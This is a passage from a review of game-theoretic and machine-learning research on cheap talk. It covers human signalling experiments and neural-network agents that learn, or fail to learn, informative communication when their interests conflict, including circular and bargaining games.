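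The excess at the two middle biases is less impressive than it looks. Cai and Wang assume that a sender who pools states 1 and 3 lets the computer name one of them at random, which lowers the predicted correlation between state and message. If the pooled states shared one message, the predictions would be 0.87 and 0.71, slightly below the results. At these biases, the receivers' actions also followed the state less closely than predicted.

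The case for overcommunication is much stronger at a bias of 4, where messages should have carried no information at all:

| Message | Times sent | Average true state | Receivers' average act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

Receivers discounted high messages, but not enough. They averaged 66 points, when always choosing 5 would have given them 72. Senders gained at their expense, which is manipulation even though receivers could have benefited from the messages. Cai and Wang calculated that, in the longest session, a receiver who believed every message would have averaged 58 points, and one who interpreted the messages as well as possible would have averaged 77.

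Senders and receivers can also both earn more than the best equilibrium predicts, as they did at biases of 1.2 and 2 in a session with milder penalties for error. At 1.2, senders averaged 95 points instead of the predicted 92, and receivers averaged 100 instead of 97.

Whether such behaviour lasts seems to depend on what people can learn from. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over 31 rounds at a bias of 4, and receivers did slightly worse at the end than at the beginning. But their players never met the same partner twice and saw only their own results. The 2001 experiments of Blume and colleagues had more rounds, repeated partners and a public history. Over time, their senders revealed their private information less often and their receivers became less gullible. Competition between senders can be more destructive. *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016)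 had two senders with private biases advise one receiver. The senders exaggerated more and more, and communication broke down.

### Why people reveal more than they should

Honesty is the obvious explanation for overcommunication, but most of Cai and Wang's senders were not honest. They sorted players by how many steps of strategic reasoning their choices implied. At a bias of 4, the steps are:

1. A naive sender tells the truth, and a naive receiver believes it.
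2. The next sender expects to be believed and names the act she wants, so she says 5 in state 1. The matching receiver subtracts 4 from what he hears.
3. A more sophisticated sender expects the subtraction and always says 9. The matching receiver ignores her and chooses 5.

Of the 32 players, only two consistently told the truth as senders. Eight were at the second step and ten at the third, four responded almost perfectly to how receivers really behaved, and eight fitted no type. The second step explains why the true state was 1 in 44% of the cases where the message was 5. These senders' lies followed such a regular pattern that they were informative.

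The classification is less certain than it seems. To reproduce the overall results, Cai and Wang had to assume that the unclassified players told the truth half the time and behaved randomly otherwise. They also tried a model in which players understand each other correctly but make mistakes, more often when the mistakes lose them few points. This model matched the correlation between states and acts almost exactly, but predicted that senders would earn 24 points on average, when they actually earned 37.

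Senders probably tell the truth partly because they dislike lying. In an experiment described in Blume, Lai and Lim's survey, Wang, Spezio and Camerer tracked senders' eyes. Senders looked too much at the payoffs for the true state, and their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies. This could equally reflect guilt or the mental effort of lying. Wood, whose study is also in the survey, estimated the effects of limited reasoning and honesty together and found that limited reasoning mattered more. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022) compared the two explanations directly in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking* and found that the vast majority of truthful messages were also the sender's best response given their beliefs about their opponents. Most of these senders therefore had a selfish reason to tell the truth, whatever they felt about lying.

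Both explanations depend on inherited language. People can feel guilty about misusing a symbol only if it already has a meaning, and the chain of reasoning above starts from what "5" ordinarily means. This starting point also explains why the most common lie was "9", when any message would do in a babbling equilibrium. But inherited language cannot fully explain the results, because participants with conflicting interests also conveyed information when Blume and colleagues used messages with no prior meaning.

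People can also miss what a speaker's choice of words reveals. In another experiment from the survey, Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters studied a public goods game in which a leader knows whether the benefit of contributing is low, intermediate or high. The group does best if both players contribute in the intermediate and high states, but the follower's willingness to contribute depends partly on not knowing which of the two it is. Leaders who could send only precise messages often claimed that an intermediate state was high. Leaders who could be vague were vague in exactly the intermediate state. A careful follower could have inferred the state from the vagueness, but followers generally did not, so vagueness remained effective.

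### Keeping senders honest without binding them

Speaking publicly can sometimes make a sender more honest. If she wants to exaggerate to one listener and play things down to another, she might mislead each of them in private, but a single public message cannot do both. According to Blume, Lai and Lim, Battaglini and Makarov tested this idea and found truthful public messages in games where private messages to either listener should have failed. They also found the reverse, where adding a second listener ruined communication with the first.

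Costs can also make signals partly reliable. Rubin and colleagues (*Communication without common interest*, 2020) tested signals that were costly, but not costly enough to align the two sides' interests. In theory, there can be a partly informative equilibrium in this case, with some dishonest signals and some disbelief, like the one that populations circled in the evolutionary models. Participants did develop partly informative communication. Because the signals were costly, the experiment does not show that cheap talk would survive the same conflict.

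Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, point out that Rubin and colleagues compared this game only with one in which interests were aligned, so the experiment could not separate the effect of paying for a signal from the effect of cheats having to pay more. Their own experiment, with 196 students in Budapest, varied the two separately. Signallers of high or low quality wanted a prize of 1,200 forints, which receivers wanted to give only to high-quality ones. In the key condition, the stronger signal cost low-quality signallers an extra 1,500 forints and high-quality signallers an extra 200, so only high-quality signallers could profit from it.

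Honesty depended much more on this difference than on what honest signallers paid. Signals remained very reliable even when high-quality signallers received money for sending them. A contract penalty that nobody ends up paying works in much the same way.

### Promises about actions

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's claim about a hunter who benefits from being believed whatever she plans to do. When speakers sent a message before choosing what to do, pairs mostly reached the better outcome, as Farrell and Rabin had suspected. Pairs did so less often when speakers had to choose first and send the message afterwards, which is the case where Aumann's argument is strongest.

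Wording seems to matter too, which is hard to explain if only payoffs count. Blume, Lai and Lim cite Charness and Dufwenberg for the finding that people's own words have a psychological effect that ready-made messages lack. In a theory of cheap talk, "I promise I'll do it" and a button marked "A" count as the same message if players use them in the same situations. People evidently treat them differently, so a promise between two students may work because of its language rather than the game they are playing.

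### From people to artificial learners

The experiments with empty symbols are the closest to what an artificial learner faces, though people still had large advantages. They knew there was another player, usually knew the payoffs and often saw the whole group's history. An urn learner knows none of this, so the 20 rounds that people needed are a poor guide to how long a machine would take. The obstacles are more likely to carry over to machines, because unequal states and extra states hinder both people and urn learners. The effect of bias should carry over too, since it also appears in evolving populations that have no language or conscience.

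The extra truth people told at a bias of 4 may depend on things a neural network lacks. A network that starts with arbitrary symbols has no literal meaning to fall back on, no discomfort about lying and no experience outside the game. Students arrive with years of experience in which most people tell the truth and lying has consequences, and half an hour of contrary evidence may not undo that. A network might still convey more than equilibrium allows, but for another reason, such as behaviour that never settles, as happened with the simulated sender of Calvano and colleagues.

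Agents built on language models fall somewhere in between, since they learned from human writing but earn no money. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, treat it as an open question whether such models reproduce, exaggerate or weaken these human habits.

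## Neural-network learners with an adjustable conflict of interest

A neural network that starts with arbitrary symbols has no prior tendency to use them honestly. Networks readily developed codes when they shared a reward, but for several years they seemed unable to communicate at all once their interests diverged. The review *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes results in which self-interested agents failed to make use of cheap talk, both when they bargained over goods and when they faced social dilemmas.

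Theory gave little reason to expect better results. Training adjusts each of a network's parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved its result. If a second network is learning at the same time, the best direction keeps changing. The usual justification for such training is that the other agent can be treated as part of the environment, but Garrido-Merchán points out that this is correct only while the other agent stays the same.

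The early experiments also did not show how much the agents' interests could conflict before their code stopped working. In *Emergent Communication under Competition*, Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) designed a game in which they could raise the conflict step by step from none to total.

### A game on a circle

The sender sees a target θ, which can be any point on a circle with equal probability. The receiver has its own target b degrees further round, but cannot see either target. It sees only the sender's message, and then chooses a point a on the circle. Each agent's loss is the distance in degrees from that point to its own target, going the shorter way round:

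- Sender: d(a, θ)
- Receiver: d(a, θ + b)
- Distance: d(x, y) = min(|x − y|, 360 − |x − y|)

When the bias b is 0, the agents have the same target. When it is 180 degrees, their targets are on opposite sides of the circle, so the two losses add up to 180 whichever point the receiver chooses. In between, the lowest possible joint loss is b, which the agents get whenever the receiver chooses a point on the shorter arc between the targets.

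Because the targets lie on a circle, a receiver with no information is on average 90 degrees from each target, whichever point it chooses. The baseline loss is therefore 90 for each agent and 180 for the two combined. On a line, a receiver with no information could do fairly well by choosing the middle.

At any bias below 180 degrees, a good enough code could leave both agents better off than not communicating. For example, if the targets are 120 degrees apart and the receiver chooses the point halfway between them, each agent loses 60 instead of 90.

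### Communication up to a point

Noukhovitch and colleagues trained networks at seven biases between 0 and 180 degrees. For each bias, they searched 100 combinations of training settings, such as learning rates, and used five random seeds. Joint loss rose with the bias, and by about 120 degrees the messages no longer transferred anything useful. The researchers conclude that communication is proportional to cooperation, and that standard learning methods can produce communication between agents that partly compete.

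"Proportional" slightly overstates the result, because joint loss can never be lower than b and so would rise with the bias even if the code stayed perfect. The failure at 120 degrees is more informative, since a perfect code would still have cut the joint loss from 180 to 120.

The main figures also come from the best runs the search found. They show that communication can emerge, which was the point in dispute, but not how often it does. If only one in fifty combinations of settings led to a code, a random search of 100 combinations would still have an 87% chance of finding at least one that did.

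The other limit matters more for stability. Noukhovitch and colleagues say that their agents generally never converge to one policy. The Crawford–Sobel model may explain why. On a line, each interval must be longer than the one before it by four times the bias. The same condition applies to the arcs of a circle, but it cannot be met there, because going all the way round leads back to the first arc, which would have to be longer than itself. So if the receiver always answers a given message with the same point, the game has no informative equilibrium at any bias above zero. There may be informative equilibria in which the agents randomise. Condorelli and Furlan (2023), in *Cheap Talking Algorithms*, note that no characterisation of the circular game's equilibria is available.

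Suppose b is 60 and the sender has six messages, each covering an arc of 60 degrees. The agents could then behave as follows:

1. The sender uses A for targets between 0 and 60 degrees. The receiver's own target is then between 60 and 120, so it answers A with 90. It answers the other messages in the same way, and F, which covers the arc just before A's, gets the answer 30.
2. A sender whose target is 30 now does better with F than with A. The same is true all round the circle, so the sender moves every message along by 60 degrees, and A comes to cover targets between 60 and 120.
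3. The receiver responds by moving its answer to A from 90 to 150, and the sender moves its messages again.

The code rotates forever. At every stage the message identifies one of six arcs, which is 2.58 bits of information, so measuring mutual information would again not reveal the rotation.

If both agents adjust gradually and at the same speed, the receiver's answers stay about halfway between the two targets, and each agent loses 30. If the receiver adjusts twice as fast, it loses 20 and the sender loses 40. Real networks are more complicated, but the example suggests that searching over learning rates may also mean choosing which agent does better.

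### Reading a sender against its interest

At a bias of 60, the joint loss is 60 whether each agent loses 30 or one loses 0 and the other 60, so it does not show how the agents share the loss. Noukhovitch and colleagues therefore also use squared losses, which total 1,800 in the first case and 3,600 in the second.

| Bias | Receiver's choice | Sender's loss | Receiver's loss | Joint loss | Sum of squared losses |
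|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Halfway between the targets | 30 | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| 60 | Its own target | 60 | 0 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 120 | Halfway between the targets | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |
| 120 | Its own target | 120 | 0 | 120 | 14,400 |
| Any | Any point, without information | 90 on average | 90 on average | 180 | 21,600 on average |

In the fourth row, the sender's messages let the receiver hit its own target exactly. The sender loses 120, when it would have lost only 90 by sending noise. This is manipulation that benefits the receiver. Both totals are still lower than they would be without information, so neither can be used to detect the manipulation. The only reliable test is to compare each agent's loss with its own baseline of 90.

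Noukhovitch and colleagues found manipulation of this kind when they replaced the separate symbols with continuous messages (numbers that can take any value). The receiver learned to use the sender's messages against the sender's interest, possibly because a network tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs, so nearby targets produce nearby numbers. The receiver can still easily read a sender that shifts its numbers a little, whereas a sender with separate symbols can abruptly give a symbol a new use.

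A sender can give away too much, though game theorists usually worry about receivers that trust too much. A sender whose average loss rises above 90 in this way could protect itself by babbling. If it is still learning, it may not do so in time, because small changes to its messages might not reduce its loss even though a large one would.

### Messages that nobody heeds

In the circular game, the receiver's only information comes from the message. If its choices follow the target, the message must have contained information about the target. Communication is much harder to detect in richer games, where agents can also see other things.

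Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, separate two requirements. An agent shows *positive signalling* if its messages are related to what it sees or does. Another agent shows *positive listening* if the messages change its behaviour. They found that networks can keep signalling even when no other agent's behaviour changes in response.

Pairs of agents trained on games much like those in the theory of promises. Both agents saw the payoffs, exchanged one free message each, and then acted at the same time. When the payoffs were the same in every round, the agents did not learn to communicate. Agents with some common interest each settled on a single act, so they had nothing to communicate, while agents with completely opposed interests cycled between acts.

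Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made the other agent's behaviour harder to predict. Each agent's messages now appeared to announce its next act. To check this, the researchers trained other pairs of agents with each message replaced by a random one before it arrived. The table gives the mutual information between an agent's message and its next act.

| Training | 2 acts each | 4 acts each | 8 acts each |
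|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Message output never trained | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| Separate networks for messages and acts | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

The messages were just as informative when nobody could receive them. This happened because each agent used the same inner layers to choose its act and its message, with separate outputs only at the end. Training organised those layers around the choice of act, so the message was likely to depend on the act too, even if the message output's own weights were still random. When agents used separate networks for the two choices, the relationship between message and act almost disappeared.

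The messages didn't influence the listeners either. Lowe and colleagues swapped one message for another, kept the rest of the round the same, and measured how much the other agent's behaviour changed. This change was within 2% of its minimum in 89% of games when each agent had two possible acts, and in 99.9% when each had eight. Listeners had little reason to attend to the messages because they could already see the payoffs. A separate network trained to predict an agent's act did about as well without the message as with it.

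This kind of intervention is more reliable than checking whether one agent's messages correlate with the other's acts. Suppose a speaker always truthfully announces 1 or 2. In half the games the listener does best by choosing the same number, and in the other half by choosing the other number. A listener that always responds correctly will choose each number equally often after each message, so the correlation over all games is zero even though the listener uses every message.

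Higher reward does not always show that agents are communicating. Lowe and colleagues accept that if identical agents earn more once they have a channel, they must be using it somehow. But if one learning method earns more than another, its agents may only have learned to act better. Switching off the channel after training is also inconclusive. Reward may fall because networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, and a network that has always received messages was never trained on silence. Reward may also stay the same even if the agents were communicating, because they can earn a high reward through a habit that needs no messages.

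### Simple learners in the Crawford–Sobel game

The circular game has no known informative equilibrium at a positive bias, so it cannot be used to test whether learners would find one. Condorelli and Furlan tested this in the original Crawford–Sobel game, with agents much simpler than neural networks. Their game has six equally likely states (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1), six messages and eleven possible acts.

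The sender estimates how well each message does in each state, and the receiver estimates how well each act does after each message. After every round, each agent moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it just received. Each usually picks the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries others, less often over time. Neither agent remembers earlier rounds, so neither can punish the other or build a reputation.

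The conditions from the theory give the best equilibrium code at each bias:

| Bias | States that share a message | Mutual information | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 | None | 2.58 bits | 0 |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 0 / 0.2, 0.4 / 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 1.46 bits | 0.017 |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | 0, 0.2 / 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.92 bits | 0.037 |
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 0 / 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.65 bits | 0.067 |
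| Above 0.3 | All (babbling) | 0 bits | 0.117 |

Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 bias levels from 0 to 0.5. All converged, typically within a million rounds, and most reached a Nash equilibrium. In the exceptions, the agents could have gained very little by changing their behaviour.

The agents communicated steadily less information as the bias rose. Between 0.1 and 0.3, they settled on either the best code for that bias or the second best, in the next row of the table. Below 0.1 they did less well. A perfect code was still an equilibrium, but they used it only when the bias was almost zero, and by about 0.05 they had fallen back to the code in the second row.

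Condorelli and Furlan suggest that the agents drop to a coarser code when the sender becomes nearly indifferent between that code and the finer one. This makes sense for a sender in a particular state. At a bias of 0.15, for example, a sender in state 0 wants an act of 0.15. Under the code in the second row of the table, it can get 0 or 0.3, which are equally far from 0.15, so a little noise in its estimates could make it send the wrong message. The suggestion cannot be true of the sender's average payoff, because the bias adds b² to the sender's loss under every code in the table, so the difference in loss between two codes doesn't depend on the bias.

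These results support the theory in two other ways. Giving the sender nine messages instead of six made no real difference, as one would expect if conflict, not vocabulary, limits communication. The learners also did not get stuck babbling at biases where they could do better.

In one variation, where low states were more common than high ones, the receiver did worse than it would have by ignoring the sender, and the sender did better. Theory doesn't predict this result, and Condorelli and Furlan say they have no convincing explanation for it, though they suspect that the receiver sometimes had several equally good acts to choose from.

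They also think their learners match people well, who in their view tend to communicate slightly less than the best equilibrium allows. That fits how Cai and Wang's receivers behaved at moderate biases. At the largest bias, however, people still conveyed information when theory predicted none, whereas these learners babbled.

### Why one learner settles and another does not

Calvano and colleagues reach almost the opposite conclusion about convergence. They prove that a sender learning by a similar method will not settle at any equilibrium of the game, except at the smallest biases. In their simulations, with 21 states and biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the sender used one or more fixed messages for the highest states and kept changing which messages it used for the rest.

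Two differences in the learners probably explain this. Experimentation fades in Condorelli and Furlan's simulations, whereas Calvano and colleagues' sender never quite stops experimenting. Calvano and colleagues' receiver also knows the sender's current policy and always gives the best response to it.

In the six-state game with a bias of 0.175, suppose the sender experiments constantly and has a third message, C, that it uses only by accident. These accidents are equally likely in every state, so a receiver who hears C should choose the average state, 0.5.

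| Stage | Message A | Message B | Message C | Receiver's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | States 0 and 0.2; act 0.1 | States 0.4 to 1; act 0.7 | Accidents; act 0.5 | 0.037 |
| 2 | State 0; act 0 | States 0.6 to 1; act 0.8 | States 0.2 and 0.4; act 0.3 | 0.017 |
| 3 | Accidents; act 0.5 | States 0.4 to 1; act 0.7 | States 0 and 0.2; act 0.1 | 0.037 |

In stage 1, a sender in state 0.4 wants 0.575, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0.7, so it switches to C. A sender in state 0.2 does the same. The receiver then learns to answer C with 0.3. This is too low for the sender in state 0.4, which goes back to B, but the sender in state 0 prefers it and switches from A to C. By stage 3 the code is the same as in stage 1, except that A and C have swapped, and the process can start again. Calvano and colleagues call the corresponding pattern in their simulations an "escalator".

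The example also shows how both sides can do better than in any equilibrium. At this bias, the best equilibrium is the code in stage 1. The code in stage 2 is finer, and the agents keep passing through it even though it cannot last. If they spend equal time in the two stages, the receiver's average loss is 0.027 instead of 0.037, and the sender gains by the same amount.

So whether a code settles can depend on whether the agents are still experimenting. Condorelli and Furlan checked that neither agent could gain much by deviating from the final code, which is one requirement for a stable convention. But if a code holds only because the agents have almost stopped trying anything else, we can't conclude that it would persist if they kept learning.

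Longer exploration also affected payoffs differently in the two studies. Condorelli and Furlan's agents came closer to the best equilibrium when they explored for longer. Calvano and colleagues found that very long exploration eventually lowered a biased sender's payoff. When interests agreed, their sender always escaped babbling and achieved at least 98% of the possible gain, though it never reached a perfect code at the standard settings.

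The gains from an unsettled code may depend on a receiver that adapts quickly. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver slower than the sender would communicate less successfully, because the sender would be adapting to behaviour that had already changed. The cycles might then grow or collapse into babbling. Sahitaj and colleagues tested neural networks only in games with two states, which leave little room for an escalator, so it is still unclear which of the two patterns larger networks would follow in the Crawford–Sobel game.

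### Anticipating how the other agent will learn

Neither agent in the rotating code anticipates the other's response. The receiver moves its answers towards its own target, the sender then changes its messages, and the receiver has to move its answers again. A receiver that anticipated this might hold back.

Foerster and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, developed a training method of this kind, called LOLA. An ordinary agent 1 adjusts its parameters θ₁ to lower its loss L₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the other agent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. As *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) explains, a LOLA agent instead lowers the loss it expects after the other agent has taken one learning step:

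L₁(θ₁, θ₂ − η∇₂L₂(θ₁, θ₂))

Here η is agent 2's learning rate, and ∇₂L₂ is the direction of change in θ₂ that increases agent 2's loss fastest. Agent 2's step depends on θ₁, so agent 1 can choose its behaviour partly for its effect on what agent 2 learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents learned to play tit for tat, cooperating after the other cooperated and defecting after it defected, though they were not rewarded for being helpful.

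*Selfish Emergent Communication*, an earlier version of Noukhovitch and colleagues' paper, tested LOLA in the circular game and reports that it improved both performance and stability, especially when the agents' interests were further apart. This is encouraging for communication without commitment, because a LOLA agent makes no commitments and minimises only its own loss.

In its basic form, LOLA requires each agent to know the other's exact parameters, which a competitor is unlikely to share. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA without this knowledge in the Coin Game, where taking coins of the other agent's colour is a form of defection. Ordinary agents took coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had access to each other's parameters, about 80% of the coins they took were their own colour, compared with about 60% when they had to estimate the parameters from behaviour.

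LOLA agents also assume that the other agent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) describes their behaviour as "arrogant", because each expects to shape the other's learning without having to adapt in return. It also notes that LOLA can push agents away from a stable point where ordinary learners would have stayed. In a game with a good equilibrium code, looking one step ahead could therefore destabilise the code as well as protect it.

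## Neural-network learners in a bargaining game

In bargaining, each agent knows something the other would like to know, and both decide what to offer and accept, whereas in the circular game one agent has all the information and the other makes all the decisions. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to divide a pool of items between themselves. Their experiment is one of the main sources of the belief that self-interested networks cannot learn to use cheap talk.

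### The rules

The pool contains three types of item, with up to five of each. Each agent has its own value for one unit of each type, from 0 to 10, and cannot see the other's values. The agents, A and B, take turns, and A always starts. On its turn, an agent either accepts the other's last proposal, which ends the game, or proposes how many of each type it would keep, with the rest going to the other agent. Both get nothing if they run out of turns, or if they agree on a proposal in which an agent would keep more items than there are.

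The turn limit is random, between 4 and 10. If both agents knew the limit was 10, A's proposal on turn 9 would be an ultimatum, because B could only accept it on turn 10 or leave with nothing.

Cao and colleagues gave the agents two possible channels:

- The *proposal channel* lets each agent see the other's proposals.
- The *symbol channel* carries up to six symbols per turn from a vocabulary of 11. The symbols have no meaning at the start and no direct effect on the rewards.

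The agents played with each channel alone, with both, and with neither. An accepted proposal is binding in all four conditions, even if the agent that accepts it has never seen it. The proposal channel therefore lets the other agent see a binding offer, while the symbols are cheap talk sent alongside an offer that may be hidden.

Some pairs were self-interested, with each agent trained on its own reward. Others were prosocial, with both trained on the sum of the two rewards. None of the agents remembered earlier games.

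### One deal in numbers

In one game, two self-interested agents who could see each other's proposals bargained over five units of item 1, five of item 2 and one of item 3. One unit of each was worth 8, 7 and 1 to A, and 8, 3 and 2 to B. The last three columns below give the rewards each proposal would have brought.

| Turn | Proposer | Items the proposer would keep | A's reward | B's reward | Joint reward |
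|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 4, 2, 0 | 30 | 38 | 68 |
| 3 | A | 3, 4, 0 | 52 | 21 | 73 |
| 4 | B | 4, 1, 0 | 37 | 35 | 72 |

A's first proposal was invalid because it asked for four units of an item when only one was available. B's second proposal, which settled the deal, gave up one more unit of item 2 than its first. This lowered B's reward by 3 and raised A's by 7. The agents achieved about 94% of the best possible joint reward, which was 77, with item 2 going to A and item 3 to B.

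If A could not see the proposals, B could claim the whole pool, worth 57 to it, without making A any less likely to accept. B would therefore do better by claiming everything, whatever its symbols had come to mean. The message "I am offering you a fair share" would fail both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, like a promise in the prisoner's dilemma. B would want to break it once A believed it, and would want A to believe it whether or not it was true.

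### Results by channel

The next table gives the joint reward as a fraction of the highest possible, averaged over 20 training runs with 128 games each.

| Agents | Proposals only | Symbols only | Both channels | No channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Agents can score about 0.75 without any cooperation, so that score is not by itself a sign of partial success. If all values from 0 to 10 are equally likely, one unit is worth 5 on average to a given agent, and about 6.8 to whichever agent values it more. An agent's share is its reward divided by what the whole pool would be worth to it. Under the same assumption, simple ways of dividing the pool have the following average results.

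| Division | One agent's share | The other's share | Joint reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent takes everything | 1 | 0 | 0.73 |
| The agents halve each type of item | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Each item goes to the agent that values it more | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 |

So self-interested agents without visible proposals did hardly better than a pair in which one agent takes everything. One agent taking everything is roughly what happened in the symbols-only games, where Cao and colleagues report that the agents randomly alternated in taking all the items. The difference between 0.75 and 0.77 means little, given a standard deviation of 0.22 in both conditions.

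When self-interested agents could see proposals, they received roughly equal shares. Dividing a joint reward of 0.87 equally gives each agent about 0.59, close to the 60% that people average in a similar game, according to data that Cao and colleagues cite. The agents also compromised, with A's final reward 0.24 lower than its opening proposal would have given it and B's 0.18 lower. Adding the symbol channel made no difference to their joint reward.

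Prosocial agents did well even with no channel. An agent that keeps every item worth more than 5 to it and gives away the rest would achieve a joint reward of about 0.93 without communicating. Exchanging symbols raised the prosocial agents' score only from 0.95 to 0.99, but this removed most of the remaining shortfall.

Oddly, prosocial agents did worse with both channels than with symbols alone. Cao and colleagues suspect a training problem. Proposals have a meaning from the start, so agents may settle for using them and never develop the better code using symbols.

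### What the messages contained

To find out what the symbols meant, Cao and colleagues trained another network to predict the agents' hidden values from the messages and the item pool. Without the messages or the pool, it was right 20% of the time.

| Agents | A's values predicted correctly | B's values predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interested | 21% | 25% |
| Prosocial | 26% | 81% |

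In the prosocial pairs, B became the speaker and A the listener, although the rewards did not assign these roles. B conveyed its values, and A compared them with its own and worked out the best division. In one game, A's first hidden proposal kept an item worth 9 to A and 10 to B. After B's message, A left the item to B, and the final division was the best possible.

Most messages between self-interested agents repeated a single symbol, whatever the items were. The network still predicted 94% of the numbers in their accepted proposals, but it did equally well when given only the item pool, because the agents nearly always proposed to keep everything. Its accuracy was therefore again no evidence of communication.

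The prosocial agents' success also depended on having prosocial partners. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues trained one agent with a community of ten, one or five of them prosocial, then tested it against the prosocial members. With symbols only, a self-interested agent took 97% to 100% of its maximum reward from them. With visible proposals, it took 76% to 88% if it could not identify its partners and 95% to 100% if it could. An agent that can't tell partners apart presumably has to make offers that self-interested ones would also accept.

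### Cooperation as a precondition for language

Cao and colleagues conclude that their self-interested agents had difficulty exchanging meaningful information through cheap talk. They see this as support for the hypothesis, from research on language evolution, that language cannot emerge without cooperation. They also cite Crawford and Sobel's result that communication ends once interests diverge far enough. But the model behind that result does not include bargaining, and it does not establish how far interests would have to diverge in this game.

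Cao and colleagues conjecture that the failure was partly due to each game standing alone. If the same agents met repeatedly, they could later punish a partner that used its symbols to promise one division but made a hidden proposal for another. The conjecture is reasonable, but agents would need to remember their partners and connect a bad deal with an earlier message. Cao and colleagues did not test it.

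### A re-run with a different result

Noukhovitch and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with the same training settings and largely reproduced the results for visible proposals, although A came out slightly ahead. With no channel, one agent again took nearly everything, but this time it was A instead of B.

The re-run did not reproduce the symbols-only result. In the original, rewards swung back and forth between the agents and averaged out to a fairly even division. In the re-run, A took nearly everything, as it did with no channel. The original code was not public, and several weeks of work with Cao and colleagues did not resolve the difference.

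Perhaps the agents would have communicated if they could have invented a code. To test this, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the symbols with a much easier channel that needed no code. An agent only had to choose whether to show or hide each of the three numbers in its proposal.

The rewards did not change. B showed much of its proposals, but A learned to hide everything. A had good reason to, because it took almost the whole pool when B could see nothing and only a little over half of the rewards when proposals were visible. Noukhovitch and colleagues conclude that we should not expect an agent to learn to communicate if it gains nothing by it, and that an agent that does better without communicating will learn not to.

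The test is good evidence that A was not simply failing to learn a code. But this channel was no longer cheap talk, since an agent could hide a number but not lie about it. B could therefore defend itself by treating a hidden proposal as a greedy one and refusing it. If A is keeping everything, B loses nothing by refusing and might get a chance to make its own offer. A would then have to show its proposals to get a deal. B did not learn to do this, so A benefited from silence partly because B kept accepting.

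The conclusion is also too broad for agents that cannot easily hide what they know. In the circular game with continuous messages, receivers work out the sender's target from its messages even when the sender would have done better without communication.

### A different ending

Noukhovitch and colleagues thought that B learned too easily to accept anything, so they removed the option to accept. Under their new rule, the game ends when an agent's proposal matches the other agent's last one. An agent that cannot see the other's proposals must now guess the division exactly.

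Both agents did equally badly without a channel, but each earned a clearly higher average reward with symbols. The total reward was still low, and Noukhovitch and colleagues describe the learning as slightly chaotic. The higher rewards show that the agents were using the symbols somehow, but not that they had settled on a code.

The new ending, which Noukhovitch and colleagues call a small modification, requires little change to the program, but it changes what an agent can achieve by lying. Suppose B's symbols have come to mean "I keep four of item 1 and one of item 2", and A responds by proposing that division. If B's hidden proposal was the same, they have a deal. If B secretly proposed to keep everything, the proposals don't match and B gets nothing from the lie. B therefore wants A to believe the message only when it is true, so the message passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests.

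The new game is much more like the battle of the sexes, with many possible divisions instead of two places to meet. The agents still disagree about which division is best, but each needs the other to know which one it has proposed. Agents built on language models already have a language, and they can also gain a lot from talking when they divide resources. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), talking raised their joint efficiency from 18.0% to 63.2% in the most competitive setting.

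### Why the symbols failed

Conflict over the items cannot be the whole explanation, because self-interested agents gained from symbols under the new ending, even though the items and the agents' private values had not changed. The game was not repeated either, so repetition is not always necessary. It might still help under the original rules, where an agent can gain from a single lie.

Moving first does not by itself determine which agent dominates. Noukhovitch and colleagues compare A's dominance to the ultimatum game, in which one player makes a single offer and the other can only accept it or leave both with nothing. But in the original experiment, A also moved first, and B took nearly everything when there was no channel. Those games lasted 3.00 turns on average, with almost no variation, which fits a routine in which A makes a proposal, B makes another and A accepts. The outcome depends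 on which agent has learned to accept the other's hidden proposal, which the rules do not determine.

Garrido-Merchán distinguishes the game theorists' question of whether informative communication is self-enforcing from the machine-learning researchers' question of whether agents trained by gradient descent will learn to use a channel. Under the original rules, talk about a hidden proposal is not self-enforcing in a single game. Talk about values does not help either, because an agent that can keep everything gains nothing from knowing what the other wants. Better training alone would therefore not have made these messages trustworthy, as long as each agent cared only about its reward in the current game. With the new ending, honest messages can be self-enforcing, and the agents learned to use them through ordinary training.

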